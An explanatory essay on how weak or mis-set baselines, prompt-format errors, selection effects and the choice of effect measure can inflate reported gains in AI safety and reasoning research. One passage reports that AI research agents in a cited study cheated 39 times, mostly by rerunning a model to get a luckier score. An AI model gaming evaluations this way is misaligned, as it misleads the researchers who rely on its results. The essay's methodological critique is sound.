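# Weak baselines and unrepresentative test conditions in AI safety and interpretability results

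## What a reported gain compares, and under which conditions

AI safety research tries to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, less likely to give dangerous, false or manipulative answers. Interpretability research studies the computations inside those models, often in the hope of controlling them better. The main result of a paper in either field is usually that a model does better on some test after the researchers apply a method. The improvement can be large because the method is good, or because the unmodified model did unusually badly on that test. This can happen when the researchers use the wrong prompt, choose an old model, or collect questions they already know the model fails. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the improvement alone.

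### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of writing and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to whatever comes next. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) says the LFM2 models were trained on 10 to 12 trillion tokens, the words and word-pieces that models process. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but hasn't been trained to treat a question as something to answer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, shows a base model treating an instruction as a passage to complete.

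Good textbooks include wrong answers so that the writer can explain the mistake. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that a base model given a multiple-choice question might therefore continue with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong. That output is a valid continuation of the text, but it scores zero as an answer.

Instruction tuning trains the base model to respond to requests, using pairs of requests and good responses. Developers wrap each pair in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's text and the assistant's text start. Only the response counts towards the training objective, so the model learns what kind of text follows the assistant marker, and in the training data that text always fulfils the request. Many developers add preference tuning, which raises the probability of responses that people preferred relative to ones they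 rejected. Chan and colleagues note that developers do not expect the markers to occur in the original training text, so the markers clearly signal that a successful answer comes next. If a researcher leaves them out, an instruction-tuned model receives its input in a format it was not tuned for.

Companies rarely deploy a model by itself either. They add a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), and often memory, search and other tools. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it, and C is the context, meaning the users, the tasks and the oversight. They imagine two medical services built on the same model. One sends a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight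 to the model. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The two services behave differently with identical weights, so no test of the weights alone could distinguish them.

### Steering, probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model runs. Much of the research covered here involves reading or changing these activations.

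Steering adds a vector to a model's activations during a run without changing the weights. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical method. The researchers averaged a model's activations over the cases where its response derailed, subtracted the average over the other cases, and scaled the difference to length one. They then multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at layer 40 at every token. A strength of zero adds nothing, so they could use it to check whether their software alone was altering the output. Steering can be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that made sense on some inputs weakened, failed or even reversed on others.

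A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations without changing them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) stresses that a probe detects correlation. A probe can therefore succeed on activations that have no influence on the model's output.

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network with a very wide middle. Researchers train it to reproduce a model's activations while keeping only a few middle units active at once, in the hope that each unit will match a recognisable concept. The concepts that appear depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary pre-training text generally lacked good units for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

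### A method that cuts harmful answers from 60% to 20%

Suppose a research team takes an instruction-tuned model and writes 500 requests for dangerous help. The unmodified model gives harmful answers to 300 of them, or 60%. The team then computes a steering vector, adds it to the model's activations, and runs the same 500 requests again. This time the model gives 100 harmful answers, or 20%. In the abstract, the team reports a drop of 40 percentage points.

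That drop is the headline effect, the improvement a paper puts in its title, abstract or main figure. It is usually the score with the method minus the baseline, which is the unmodified model's score on the same test, here 60%. A comparator is a method with the same goal that is simpler or takes fewer resources. The obvious one here is an instruction in the system prompt to decline dangerous requests. A control condition is a sham version of the method that should have no effect if the team's explanation is right. For example, the team could add a random vector of the same length. If that also reduced harmful answers to 20%, the drop would be real, but the direction the team computed would not be the reason for it.

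Drug trials have for decades had fairly close counterparts to the baseline, the control condition and the comparator. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes several control groups, including one that gets no treatment, one that gets a placebo and one that gets a different active drug. One difference is that the researcher sets up the unmodified model, and can set it up badly, whereas a patient arrives in whatever state the illness has produced.

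The test regime consists of the model, prompt format, inputs and scoring used to produce a number. For the invented result, these are the particular model tested, the format of the team's requests, the 500 requests themselves, and the rule or judge that decided whether an answer was harmful. A measurement is out-of-regime if these conditions differ from the ones in which developers trained the model to work or in which people will use it. Chan and colleagues compare this to taking image classifiers trained only to tell benign tumours from malignant ones and testing how well they guess a patient's gender. The classifiers may do worse on older patients. Even if that is true, it is not evidence that classifiers trained to recognise gender share the bias.

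### Three questions the number leaves open

*Did the team measure the baseline properly?* The 60% is a sound baseline if the team ran the model as its developers intended, with its chat template and sensible settings. Suppose the team left out the template's markers, and that with them the unmodified model gives harmful answers only 30% of the time. Then correct formatting alone would account for 30 of the 40 points. Reference scores that understate a method's performance are common elsewhere in machine learning. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers analysed included at least one result significantly worse than another paper had already recorded with the same method.

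*Would something cheaper do as well?* If the sentence in the system prompt brings harmful answers down to 18%, the steering vector works and there is little reason to use it. The FDA keeps these matters apart too, treating whether a drug works and how it compares with another drug as separate purposes of a trial. It also warns that a rival treatment can look weak because the trial gave too low a dose. A careless one-line instruction, tried once, is a low dose. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model build simple rivals to deep-learning methods from 36 studies in leading scientific journals. The rivals matched or beat the published method in 12. That is a lot of studies for which a cheap alternative would have sufficed, though in the other 24 the published method kept its lead. (They call these rivals baselines, as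 much of the literature does, which is one reason to have a separate word for the comparator.)

*Would the gain appear in realistic use?* A gain transfers if it also appears under other test conditions, and realistic use is the condition that matters most for safety. The 500 requests may look nothing like what users type. The team may also have kept only requests that the model had answered in a pilot run. The FDA discusses the same kind of selection in drug trials. If many patients in a trial have already failed to respond to the older drug, the trial favours the new one, and its result does not extend to patients in general. The result is still good evidence about patients like those in the trial, and the guidance calls such evidence clinically valuable.

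A gain measured under one set of conditions may not carry over to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in pre-release tests and performance in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried different kinds of prompts on three leading models and found that one prompt, meant to help users check answers, raised one model's score to the maximum but left another's unchanged. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) for their own safety decisions, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews are a small sample, but the interviewees have experience building such tests.

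A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. For example, three teams could report the same drop from 60% to 20%, and a later study could supply the details they left out.

| Share of harmful answers | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, correct chat format | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| With the method, correct chat format | 20% | 20% | 20% |
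| With a written instruction, correct chat format | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Realistic use, without the method | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Realistic use, with the method | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Team A measured its baseline correctly, but a written instruction does slightly better than its method, and users would notice no change from the method. Team B omitted the chat markers and reported a gain four times too large. An instruction cannot produce the remaining gain, but that gain also disappears in realistic use. Team C omitted the chat markers too, and an instruction beats its method on the test. However, its method halves harmful answers to real users, which is the result a company would care about, and the published figure does not show this.

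### How this differs from fraud, chance and failure to generalise

None of the three teams made up data. The US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data, and falsification as manipulating the research, or changing or omitting results, so that the record misrepresents the research. The definition excludes honest error. Teams B and C ran the tests they described and reported the results accurately. If Team B had also measured the 30% and left it out of the paper, that would have been closer to falsification.

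*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) distinguishes weak baselines, which make published results too positive, from reporting biases, which keep negative results from being published.

Sampling error doesn't explain the difference between the 40-point gain and Team B's 10-point gain in the correct format either. With 500 requests per run, and treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the 40-point difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.2 × 0.8/500), or about 2.8 percentage points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34 to 46 points. The 10-point gain is far outside that interval, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the interval accounts only for which requests the team happened to draw. With 50,000 requests of the same kind, it would shrink to about half a point either side of the same 40.

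*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. Such tests are worth asking for, but a study with strong statistics can still be weak in other ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials with human participants, lists statistical validity as one of four kinds of validity. The other three concern whether the measure captures what it should, whether the treatment caused the difference, and whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings.

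Repeating the experiment would not expose the problem either, because a second laboratory using Team B's code would drop the same markers and get 60% and 20% again. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* draws on a distinction between obtaining the same results and arriving at the same scientific conclusion. Team B's results can be reproduced any number of times without settling whether its conclusion holds.

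This problem is most easily confused with an ordinary failure to generalise, in which the method stops working under new conditions. For example, a steering vector computed from English requests might reduce harmful answers to 20% in English but leave them at 60% in Finnish, the same rate as without steering. Team B's method leaves harmful answers at 20% both with and without the markers, and only the unmodified model's score changes between the two formats.

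## How the starting score determines the size of a gain

Team B's gain shrank only because its baseline was lower in the correct chat format. A baseline limits the possible gain even when researchers measure it correctly. If a model gives harmful answers to 6% of requests, no method can lower that rate by more than 6 points. This distance between the baseline and the best possible score is called the headroom. One team reported that misalignment fell 36 points, from 45% to 9%, after it trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI. A model that started below 36% could not have improved by that much.

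Medical statisticians have argued about this problem since at least the 1950s, because a drug's benefit also depends on how likely patients were to fall ill without it. They measure benefit in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two results looks larger.

### Four ways to state one result

The invented method cuts harmful answers from 60% to 20%. The absolute difference is the 40-point drop in the team's abstract, which means 40 fewer harmful answers per 100 requests. A fall from 41% to 1% is also 40 points, but it nearly eliminates the problem, while the invented method still leaves harmful answers to one in five requests.

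The relative reduction divides the difference by the baseline failure rate, which gives 40/60, or 67%. A reader can't tell from it how common the failures were. *What's the Risk* points out that risks of 0.2% and 0.1% have the same ratio as risks of 90% and 45%. The relative change also depends on which outcome the researchers count. If harmful answers fall from 2% to 1%, they halve, but harmless answers rise only from 98% to 99%. Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, wrote about this asymmetry in 1958, in a paper whose title Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) reuse for *Shall we count the living or the dead?*

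Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the invented result, the odds of a harmless answer rise from 40/60, about 0.67, to 80/20, or 4, so the odds ratio is 6. Counting harmful answers instead gives 1/6, which carries the same information. People read an odds ratio of 6 as "six times as common", when harmless answers only doubled. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn about this misreading in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, using the same pair of numbers, 0.4 and 0.8. They also show that a small gain near the top of the scale can have a large odds ratio, such as 8.29 for a rise of 3.5 points from 96% to 99.5%.

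The share of the gap closed compares the gain with the headroom:

share closed = (treated − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

When scores count harmless answers, the share of the gap closed is (80 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 67% again. With a ceiling of 100%, this share always equals the relative reduction in failures, because the gap is the failure rate. It therefore has the same drawback. Moving a model from 98% to 99% closes half the gap, as does moving it from 20% to 60%.

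### One odds ratio at four baselines

Suppose a method multiplies the odds of a good answer by 4 for every model. A baseline of 75% means odds of 3. The method raises them to 12, which gives a score of 12/13, or 92.3%. The same calculation at other baselines gives the following results.

| Baseline | Score with the method | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57.1% | 32.1 | 43% |
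| 50% | 80.0% | 30.0 | 60% |
| 75% | 92.3% | 17.3 | 69% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 | 74% |

A team that tested this method on the weakest model would report a gain almost nine times as large, in points, as a team that tested it on the strongest. If both teams instead reported the share of the gap closed, the strongest model would have the better result. The method is the same in every row, and neither team would have made a mistake.

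Very low baselines also reduce the gain. With an odds ratio of 4, the gain is largest at a baseline of one third, where it is 33.3 points, and falls to about 12 points at a baseline of 5%. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, derived a similar curve for drugs, in which patients at moderate risk benefit most. A researcher could therefore get the largest gain from such a method by choosing a model that answers roughly a third of the questions correctly.

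### The dispute over a constant measure

The table assumes that the odds ratio stays at 4. If odds ratios were generally constant across baselines, a researcher could measure the ratio at one baseline and predict the gain at any other. Medical statisticians call such a measure portable. Doi and colleagues argued that the odds ratio is portable and should replace the risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it.

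Xiao and colleagues tested whether the odds ratio varies with the baseline risk in 40,243 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database, each of which pools at least three studies. In nearly half, the rank correlation between the two was stronger than 0.5 in either direction, and most of the correlations were negative. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact. With only three studies, a correlation stronger than 0.5 occurs by chance a third of the time. Also, when a control group happens to have more events than expected, the measured baseline risk rises and the measured odds ratio falls, which produces a negative correlation even if the true odds ratio is constant.

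Xiao, Chu and colleagues' later objection, in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), doesn't depend on those correlations. They call Doi and colleagues' argument circular because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then finds the odds ratio constant under that model. They conclude that neither the odds ratio nor the risk ratio is universally portable, and they recommend reporting how an effect varies with baseline risk.

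Huitfeldt and colleagues think that how a treatment works determines which measure of its effect stays constant across groups. If penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in a fixed fraction of patients, regardless of their risk, it removes the same fraction of cases in every group, so the risk ratio stays constant. For side effects that the drug causes, the constant measure is the ratio of the proportions of people who avoid them with and without the drug. They acknowledge that these are strong assumptions.

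Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, favour the absolute difference because researchers can generalise it while adjusting for fewer differences between populations. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, they find that this advantage holds only over part of the range of baseline risks. Their example shows why a difference measured in one group may not apply to another. A blood pressure drug reduced strokes to 0.6 times the untreated rate in people at mild risk and people at moderate risk. The absolute reduction was 0.6 percentage points in the mild-risk group, where doctors would have to treat 167 people to prevent one stroke, and 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group, where they would have to treat 13.

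These choices matter for predicting what the invented method would do to a model that starts at 30% harmful answers instead of 60%. A constant difference of 40 points predicts −10%, which is impossible. A constant relative reduction predicts 10%, and a constant odds ratio predicts 6.7%. A filter that catches two thirds of harmful answers regardless of the request would fit the relative reduction. A steering vector that raised the log-odds of refusal by the same amount on every request would fit the odds ratio for each request, but the odds ratio calculated from the total score would usually be closer to 1 and would vary with the mix of easy and hard requests. The team can't tell which of these the method resembles from the 60% and 20% figures alone, so it would have to test the method at several baselines.

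### Small gaps and low floors

Safety researchers increasingly report gains as the share of the gap closed. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner use this measure to score training methods that AI agents devised for problems such as deception and sycophancy. The measure puts benchmarks with different baselines on one scale, but it becomes erratic when the gap is small.

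The benchmarks contain about 200 examples on average. Suppose a 200-question test is run twice independently, once without a method and once with it, and the method has no effect. At a baseline of 25%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.3 points, or 6% of the 75-point gap to a perfect score. At a baseline of 95%, the standard error is only 2.2 points, but that is 44% of the 5-point gap, so the method could easily seem to close or widen the gap by nearly half.

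Chen and colleagues avoid this by excluding any benchmark on which the untrained model scores above 0.9. They also exclude scores below 0.05, since the model may simply lack the ability in question. From the remaining models, they choose the one with the most room to improve. These choices make the share more stable, but the results then describe models with plenty of room to improve, so someone who applied the same method to a better model should expect a gain of fewer points.

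When the ceiling is a measured score instead of 100%, it can fall below the baseline. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied strong models trained on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. Its "performance gap recovered" takes the strong model's gain over the weak model's score and divides it by the gain the strong model makes when trained on correct answers, which is the ceiling. If the weak model scores 61%, the ceiling is 60% and the new method scores 62%, the formula gives 1/(−1), or −100%, even though the new method has the highest score. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the measure invalid in such cases.

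In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose two models with a substantial performance gap. Their AI agents recovered 0.97 of that gap, while the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand recovered 0.23. Recovering 0.97 of a gap could mean gaining 30 points or 3, depending on the gap's size. When the team tried another of the agents' leading ideas, which had recovered 0.78, on a production model and its data, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal out of the production model, so this is weak evidence against the idea, but it does show why the share recovered in one setting is a poor predictor of the points gained in another.

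The baseline in the formula can also be so bad that almost any result looks good. Researchers test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring the loss, meaning how badly the model predicts text. Many report the fraction of loss recovered relative to setting the activations to zero, which makes the model predict very badly. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder then recovers 98% of the loss. If replacing the activations with their average gave a loss of 3, the same autoencoder would recover 80% relative to that baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists scores under these two baselines as not comparable.

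Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% against the zero baseline. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

Physics teachers have used the same formula, which they call normalised gain, since 1998 to compare courses whose students start with different knowledge. Richard Hake preferred it because it did not correlate with starting scores in his data. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) examined 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalised gain favoured groups with high starting scores. Other researchers they cite found the opposite bias. A fixed odds ratio would produce the bias that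 Nissen and colleagues found, since the share closed in the table above rises from 43% to 74% as the starting score rises.

### Scores near 50% on two-option questions

On a test that offers a harmful action and a harmless one, a model that picks at random will choose the harmful action about 50% of the time (the chance level), so it looks harmful even though it has no leaning either way. A model that always picks option A also scores 50% if the harmful action is option A in half the questions. So does a model that firmly chooses harm on half the questions and firmly avoids it on the rest. Only this last model has a disposition to harm that training could remove.

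To tell these models apart, researchers need to ask each question repeatedly, in both answer orders and in several wordings. The random picker will change its answer when they repeat a question. The model that always picks A will give the same letter each time, but its chosen action will change when they swap the options. The model with firm views will choose the same action throughout. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) provides measures for this. Action entropy is highest when a model splits its choices evenly and zero when it always makes the same one. A separate consistency score measures whether the model chooses the same action when the question form changes. A model that always picks A has zero entropy and low consistency, provided the question forms include both orders.

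A model can give consistent answers when a question is repeated unchanged and still be swayed by the order of the options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical comparisons and got the same winner 98.6% of the time, yet reversing the two options changed 8.8% of choices in one study and 8.5% in another. Overall scores can also hide this effect. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items when only the position of the options changed. These switches mostly cancelled out, so using one fixed order instead of averaging over three changed the overall rate of abstaining by only 0.21 points. *GYROval* (2026) describes a far stronger preference for position in an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, where GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time. The researchers removed the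 bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models may use "always pick A" to express indifference when a question forces a choice. In one comparison involving a sum of money, GPT-4o picked A in either order, but it showed a definite preference when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000. On this reading, GPT-4o was close to undecided at the original sum. Treating the order-dependent choices as 50–50 also improved predictions of the model's other choices. The paper found that such order effects become rare in larger models. Ambiguous questions still need particular care, because models' answers became much less consistent when *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) changed the question type in ambiguous moral scenarios.

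A small effect can produce a large gain when the model starts out undecided. A small increase in the log-odds of an answer changes its probability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same increase changes the probability about five times as much at 50%. If the average of 50% comes from firm answers in both directions, the increase will barely change it. A drop from 50% to 20% harmful choices could therefore mean that a method overcame a real disposition, or that it supplied a mild preference where the model had none.

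### Regression to the mean

Researchers can also create a high baseline by selecting prompts on which a model has just failed. There are good reasons to test on failures, but researchers can't use the same score both to select the prompts and as the baseline.

Suppose a team runs a model once on 1,000 prompts, each with a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. About 100 prompts do, and the team keeps only those, so its baseline is 100%. It then applies a method that does nothing and samples new answers. About 10 of the 100 prompts now produce harmful answers, so the rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 10%. As with Team B's missing chat markers, a larger sample would only make the false gain look more precise.

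This is regression to the mean. When chance contributes to an extreme measurement, the next one tends to be less extreme. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, after finding that very tall parents had children who were on average shorter than they were. It regularly distorts evaluations of health programmes. *Implementation Science Workshop* discusses schemes for patients who use the most medical care in a year. Those patients will probably use less the following year without any scheme, so an ineffective scheme can appear to save money.

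Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. If p is a prompt's chance of failing, the chance that a prompt selected for one failure fails again is

E[p²]/E[p] = mean + variance/mean

If each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of failing, the failure rate doesn't vary between prompts, and about 10% of those that fail a first run will fail again on a second. Now suppose 900 of the prompts fail 2% of the time and 100 fail 82% of the time. The average is still 10%, and the first run still produces about 100 failures, but about 68% of those prompts fail again on the second run. A useless method tested only on the prompts that failed the first run would then appear to gain 32 points instead of 90.

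In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts through Google's small Gemma 3n E4B model, five times each at first and then 150 times each in a separate run. In the first run, 84 prompts failed at least once. Eight of those never failed in the 150 later attempts, while 214 prompts that had passed all five attempts later failed at least once. The overall failure rate was 0.63% in both runs, so the model had not changed. Most of the 84 prompts were real weak spots, although requiring only one more failure in 150 attempts is a lenient test. One of the researchers also checked 200 answers from the study by hand and found that about a fifth of those the automated judge had called failures were not failures.

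A team can correct this by running the unmodified model again on the selected prompts and using only the new answers as the baseline. In the example with equal prompts, the failure rate is then 10% both with and without the method, so the false gain disappears. This works only if the new answers can differ from the old ones. If the team always takes the model's most probable answer, the unmodified model will repeat nearly all its failures, and the baseline will stay near 100%. A method that merely disturbs the model could still change some of those answers and appear to help. In that case, the team needs new wordings or new prompts of the same kind, chosen without looking at how the model answers them.

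Selecting the best of many methods also biases its score upwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their agents' best score, which is the highest of about 150 noisy results. The team confirmed 39 cases of cheating by the agents. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and this was the only form of cheating that reached the top three. To counter the bias, the team chose among the leading methods using a benchmark that the agents had never seen, then ran an audit that had played no part in the choice.

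## Baselines measured with the wrong prompts and settings

Regression to the mean distorts a baseline through the choice of questions. Researchers can also measure a baseline wrongly on well-chosen questions, as the invented Team B did by leaving out the chat markers. In such cases, the same model could have scored better without any training if the researchers had changed the prompt or the way they read its answers.

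A baseline can score too low because of how it was tested. The model may handle the prompt format poorly, or the scoring program may miss correct answers written in an unexpected place. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, may not suit the model. A low limit on output length may also cut the model off before it reaches an answer.

In the best-documented case, several teams reported in 2025 that models got much better at mathematics after training with rewards that contained little or no information about which answers were right.

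### How learning a format can look like learning mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the rewarded answers. The program usually looks for the final answer in one place, often inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. A correct answer outside the box gets a reward of 0, so the model learns to box its answers as well as to get them right.

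Suppose a scoring program counts only boxed answers, and a model solves 70% of the problems on a test but boxes only 70% of its answers, right and wrong alike. It scores 49%. Training then raises the share of boxed answers to 98% without changing the model's mathematical ability. The score rises to 68.6%, and the researchers report a gain of almost 20 points in mathematical reasoning. If the program had also counted unboxed answers, the model would have scored 70% before training.

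*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much answer format affects scores by scoring the same stored outputs twice. On a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed, Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer with a sentence naming option B, while a version trained on mathematics put the B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. Over 500 questions from the same science benchmark, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with such a program and 9.8 points with one that also read answers stated in the text.

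Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from a change of format. When other language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's program, the share was 77%. Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts and applied some of the scoring programs to benchmarks that the programs' developers don't use them for, so these figures are not estimates for any published result.

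The choice of program could even turn a gain into a loss. On the 500 science questions, a program that falls back on letters in the text gave a gain of 1.0 point, while one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points.

The effect almost disappeared for a larger pair of models, with 32 billion weights each, whose base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. It was also close to zero on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, because there the base and trained models both boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's program could read.

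### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical training, and tested it mainly on MATH-500. They replaced the true reward with steadily worse ones. One version rewarded the answer that the model gave most often before this training. Another rewarded any response that contained a filled box, whatever was in it. A third rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong one. A fourth gave rewards at random, which served as a control because it could not give the model any information about mathematics. The team also tried another group's method, which trains on a single example with its correct answer.

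| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, first release | Gain, paper of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +24.6 | +29.1 |
| Most common answer | +23.2 | +27.1 |
| One example | +21.4 | +26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | +21.2 | +24.1 |
| Box only | +19.8 | +13.8 |
| Random | +15.8 | +21.4 |

The first column comes from Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an article that one of the paper's co-authors published with the first release. The paper's gains start from a baseline of 49.4%. Some gains changed by 5 or 6 points between the two versions, but in both versions, the random reward produced well over half the gain of the true reward.

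Unlike the Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little from the incorrect and random rewards, or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the flawed rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model, while true rewards had a clear advantage.

Shao and colleagues presented these results as a warning, because many teams had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, where a large gain could come from a reward that carries no information. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

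### A baseline of 49% or 64%

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores for the same models from Qwen's own reports or an independent re-evaluation. Most of the papers' baselines were much lower. In several papers, the trained model did worse than the untrained model had in these other evaluations. Chandak and colleagues suggested that better answer parsing, the recommended temperature, a longer output limit or a few worked examples in the prompt could have produced similar improvements without training.

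Qwen2.5-Math-7B's baseline score on MATH-500 is 64.3% in the re-evaluation and 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. The 14.9-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards reported in the first release.

But the two figures come from different test setups. Chandak and colleagues took the higher one from another paper and did not re-score any of the trained models. In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected that a better setup might add 15 points to the scores of trained and untrained models alike, which would leave the gains intact. The critics replied that, to their knowledge, the teams had not released the trained weights, so nobody could check. They also repeated their main point that if better settings raise the score as much as training does, the training has not been shown to improve reasoning. The reader finally concluded that the papers gave too little evidence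 for their conclusions, which could still be true. This was a milder verdict than the essay had first suggested, and given the evidence in the essay, it seems to me to be all anyone could claim at the time.

Shao and colleagues' own appendix settles much of the dispute over the baseline. They ran the untrained model on MATH-500 with five different prompts.

| Prompt | Score | Responses with a readable answer |
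|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A label reading "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the independent re-evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From another training project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Switching to the re-evaluation's prompt raised the score by 12.2 points, most of the disputed 14.9. The filler text added 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards, although Shao and colleagues note that other random text doesn't always help. For their main experiments, they used the prompt that Qwen's developers supply. It wasn't an obviously bad choice, but it gave the lowest score of the five.

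Unreadable answers explain only part of the spread in scores. The model scored 6.4 points higher with the "Math Problem" label than with the default prompt, even though fewer of its answers were readable, so the prompt must also have affected how well it solved the problems.

*Spurious Rewards* describes its findings as robust across prompts, and models trained with the default prompt, the "Math Problem" label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt did end up with similar scores. But when the final scores are similar, a higher baseline means a smaller gain, as it did for Team B. With the default prompt, random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points to 70.8%, and true rewards raised it by 29.1 points to 78.5%. If the model reached the same scores from the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt's baseline of 63.2%, random rewards would add 7.6 points and true rewards 15.3. True rewards would then have about twice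 the effect of random ones, whereas the published gains make the two look similar.

The best prompt format varies between models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested base models with and without a template that frames the input as a question to answer. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more questions with a suitable template, but Qwen2.5 models did best without one, answering every question. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) offers a likely reason: Qwen's developers used so much synthetic data in pre-training that their base models already follow instructions. Applying one template to every model may therefore understate the baseline for some of them, depending on how each was trained.

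### Re-running the models under one protocol

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) carried out the independent re-evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran trained and untrained models with the same software, tuned the sampling settings for each model, used appropriate templates and repeated every test with several random seeds.

In preliminary experiments, changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on a different computing cluster changed one model's score by up to 8. Scores were least stable on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Short output limits also lowered scores, and instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat templates.

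Many published gains disappeared under the common protocol. Most of the models that other teams had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B showed no significant improvement over that model, a small one already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. These included the OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR was the exception and improved significantly across benchmarks.

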